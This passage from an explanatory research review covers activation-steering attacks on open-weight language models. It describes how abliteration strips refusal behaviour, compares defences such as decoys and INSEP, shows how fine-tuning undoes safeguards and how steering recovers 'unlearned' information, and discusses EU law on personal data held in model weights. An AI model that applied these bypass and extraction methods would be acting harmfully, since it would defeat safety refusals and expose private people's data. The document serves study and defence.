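On Llama 3 8B, the decoys cut the success rate of the standard attack from 85% to 1.8%. But removing one direction, measuring again, and then removing the next raised the success rate to 65%, and even the best trained defence that Muhamed and colleagues compared allowed 58%. They also assumed that the attacker would not fine-tune the model and had no copy of it from before the decoys were added. The second assumption fails if someone adds decoys to a model that others have already downloaded.

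A decoy leaves the real signal in place for a patient attacker to find. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, instead trained models so that harmful and harmless requests look alike along the direction an attacker would measure. If an activation's reading along that direction has means m₁ and m₂ for the two kinds of request, and variances s₁² and s₂², their separability is

(m₁ − m₂)² / (s₁² + s₂²)

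With means of 4 and 0 and variances of 1, this ratio is 8. If training moves the first mean to 1, the ratio falls to 0.5, and the attacker's estimate contains much less of the difference between the two kinds of request. Other parts of the training objective keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so the model has to base its refusals on something other than that direction.

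Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models, in the broadest test of this kind so far. On Qwen2.5 7B, INSEP lowered the harm score from 0.80 to 0.05 under standard abliteration, and from 0.85 to 0.17 under Heretic, a tool that searches automatically for an effective edit.

They also penalised defences for incoherent or evasive replies, needless refusals and lost knowledge. By this overall measure, INSEP had the best average on all eight models, while each of the other six defences did worse than no defence on at least one model. A defence can achieve a low harm score and still leave the model barely usable. One reduced the harm score to 0.003 on a small Llama model, which then refused 86% of harmless requests.

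INSEP's results are limited because most of the attacks used prompts that overlapped with its training data, and none involved searching for a new steering direction on the defended model. The evaluation also left out attackers who fine-tune the model.

Fine-tuning is a serious omission, because anyone who can edit a model's weights can usually train it too. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2026) tested five safeguards against harmful fine-tuning and found all five remained vulnerable to abliteration. When one of the safeguards was combined with training against abliteration, fine-tuning attacks still succeeded 43% of the time and abliteration 67%. According to *TamperBench* (2026), developers of such safeguards often report that they withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but outside testers have found that the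 best last only several hundred.

It is unclear how much these defences would help against privacy steering. A refusal to disclose someone's sexual orientation probably shares features with other policy refusals, so protecting one kind from steering may partly protect the other. But Nakka and colleagues steered individual attention heads with vectors built from questions about people, whereas these defences mainly target one direction built from harmful requests. Researchers could test this by repeating the head-steering experiment on a hardened model that they had also trained on details about invented people, and asking it about those people.

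### Keeping information out of the weights

No form of steering can recover a phone number that the model never learned. The simplest way to keep a model from learning personal information is to filter its training text. Software can find and delete most phone numbers and email addresses by their format, but sexual orientation can be revealed in ordinary words, such as a mention of Corin Aldbury's husband. Strict filters would also delete information that a model should give out, such as a pharmacy's number.

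Given the results of Noor and colleagues, deduplication, the removal of repeated passages, should help most with records that appear many times. But it usually compares passages of text, so it may keep several different pages that contain Dagny Worrell's number.

The noise in differentially private training provides a mathematical guarantee. If D and D′ are two training sets that differ by one example, M is the training procedure, and S is any set of models it might produce, then

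P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) in S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Marchyok and colleagues tested GPT-Neo with ε = 8, which is a weak formal guarantee. Since e⁸ is about 2,981, an outcome with a 1 in 10,000 chance if the training data leaves out Dagny Worrell's email could have a chance of up to about 30% if the data includes it.

The protection was much better in practice. With plain sampling, the number of real email addresses recovered from the TREC model fell from 716 to 25, and phone numbers fell from 135 to none. On Enron, phone numbers fell from 1,957 to 568. Some of the remaining numbers may have appeared in many emails, which weakens the guarantee. Adding UniLeak's vectors raised the Enron count only from 568 to 572.

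Because this protection is in the weights, downloading the model doesn't remove it. The noise also lowers the model's quality, because it makes everything else harder to learn. Marchyok and colleagues cite earlier findings of a substantial loss as a reason few developers use the method, but they did not measure the loss. They applied the method only during fine-tuning, so it did not protect information that GPT-Neo had already learned.

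### Recovering what unlearning was meant to remove

Unlearning is attractive when someone asks a developer to delete their details from a trained model. In *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024) tested whether steering could recover unlearned information. Their first target was a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books.

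For each of 62 questions, they wrote versions that replaced the identifying names with unrelated ones. They subtracted the average activation for these versions from the activation for the original question, which gave a vector pointing towards the forgotten subject. They added this vector while the model chose the first token of its answer, and sampled 2,000 answers to each question.

Sampling that many answers usually produces the right one, so the researchers also tested whether it stood out. They scored each answer by how common its most frequent word was across all the answers. The AUC, here the probability that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, was 0.98 for the original model and 0.75 after unlearning. Steering raised it to 0.92. This test is stricter than counting a success if any of 66 settings works, because it measures whether someone could pick out the right answer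 without already knowing it.

The method failed on narrower information. In a model trained to forget two fictitious authors, correct answers to almost every question were no more frequent with steering than without it. In models where an editing method called ROME had replaced single facts with false ones, steering made the false answer less likely but did not restore the true one. Seyitoğlu and colleagues suggest that a model can link Harry Potter to his best friend in many ways, but an author to a birthplace in perhaps only one.

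A private person's phone number is much more like the author's birthplace. That is mildly encouraging for Dagny Worrell, but the failure of one steering method doesn't prove that the information is gone. Patil and colleagues, whom Seyitoğlu and colleagues cite, recovered facts that ROME was supposed to have deleted, although their attack returned a list of candidates with no way to tell which was right.

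Unlearning held up less well in later audits that allowed fine-tuning. Che, Casper and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. They tested knowledge of hazardous biology, so their results don't show how often this would work for one person's details. ReGap, the fine-tuning method described earlier, recovered email addresses that a model had stopped giving after unrelated training. An unlearning audit that uses only ordinary questions, or only steering, can therefore miss information that remains in the weights.

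### When a model counts as holding personal data

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, set out its test of reasonably likely extraction in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Under this test, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract data about the people in its training set directly from the model, or that a user could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not.

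The answer depends on the model and on who can access it. The Board distinguishes a public model, which unknown people may attack with unknown methods, from one that only a company's employees can use. Steering needs suitable hardware and some skill, but the methods are public and one vector can work for many questions. It would be hard to argue that nobody is reasonably likely to try it on a popular open-weight model. A privacy refusal alone is therefore poor evidence that such a model is anonymous.

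A successful steering attack does not prove that the weights contain personal data, because the answer may be a base-rate guess. Controls for guessing therefore matter in law as well as in research. The reply itself may be personal data even if it is wrong, because it makes a claim about an identifiable person.

The Board's opinion guides regulators, but courts have the final say on what the law means. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that records with names replaced by codes can be personal data for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each could reasonably identify the people in them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the legal definition of personal data, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

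Such a rule would help an organisation that holds coded records and cannot decode them. It would probably matter less for questions about named people, because anyone who asks for Dagny Worrell's phone number already knows who the number belongs to. It would still be harder to decide whether the number can be extracted, and the answer could differ between a business that only sends text to a hosted model and one that holds the weights and can steer it.

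If a model contains her number, she may have a right to have it erased, and a stronger refusal would not erase it. The developer could retrain the model without her web page, at great expense, or try to remove the number through unlearning, but neither would change the copies others had already downloaded.
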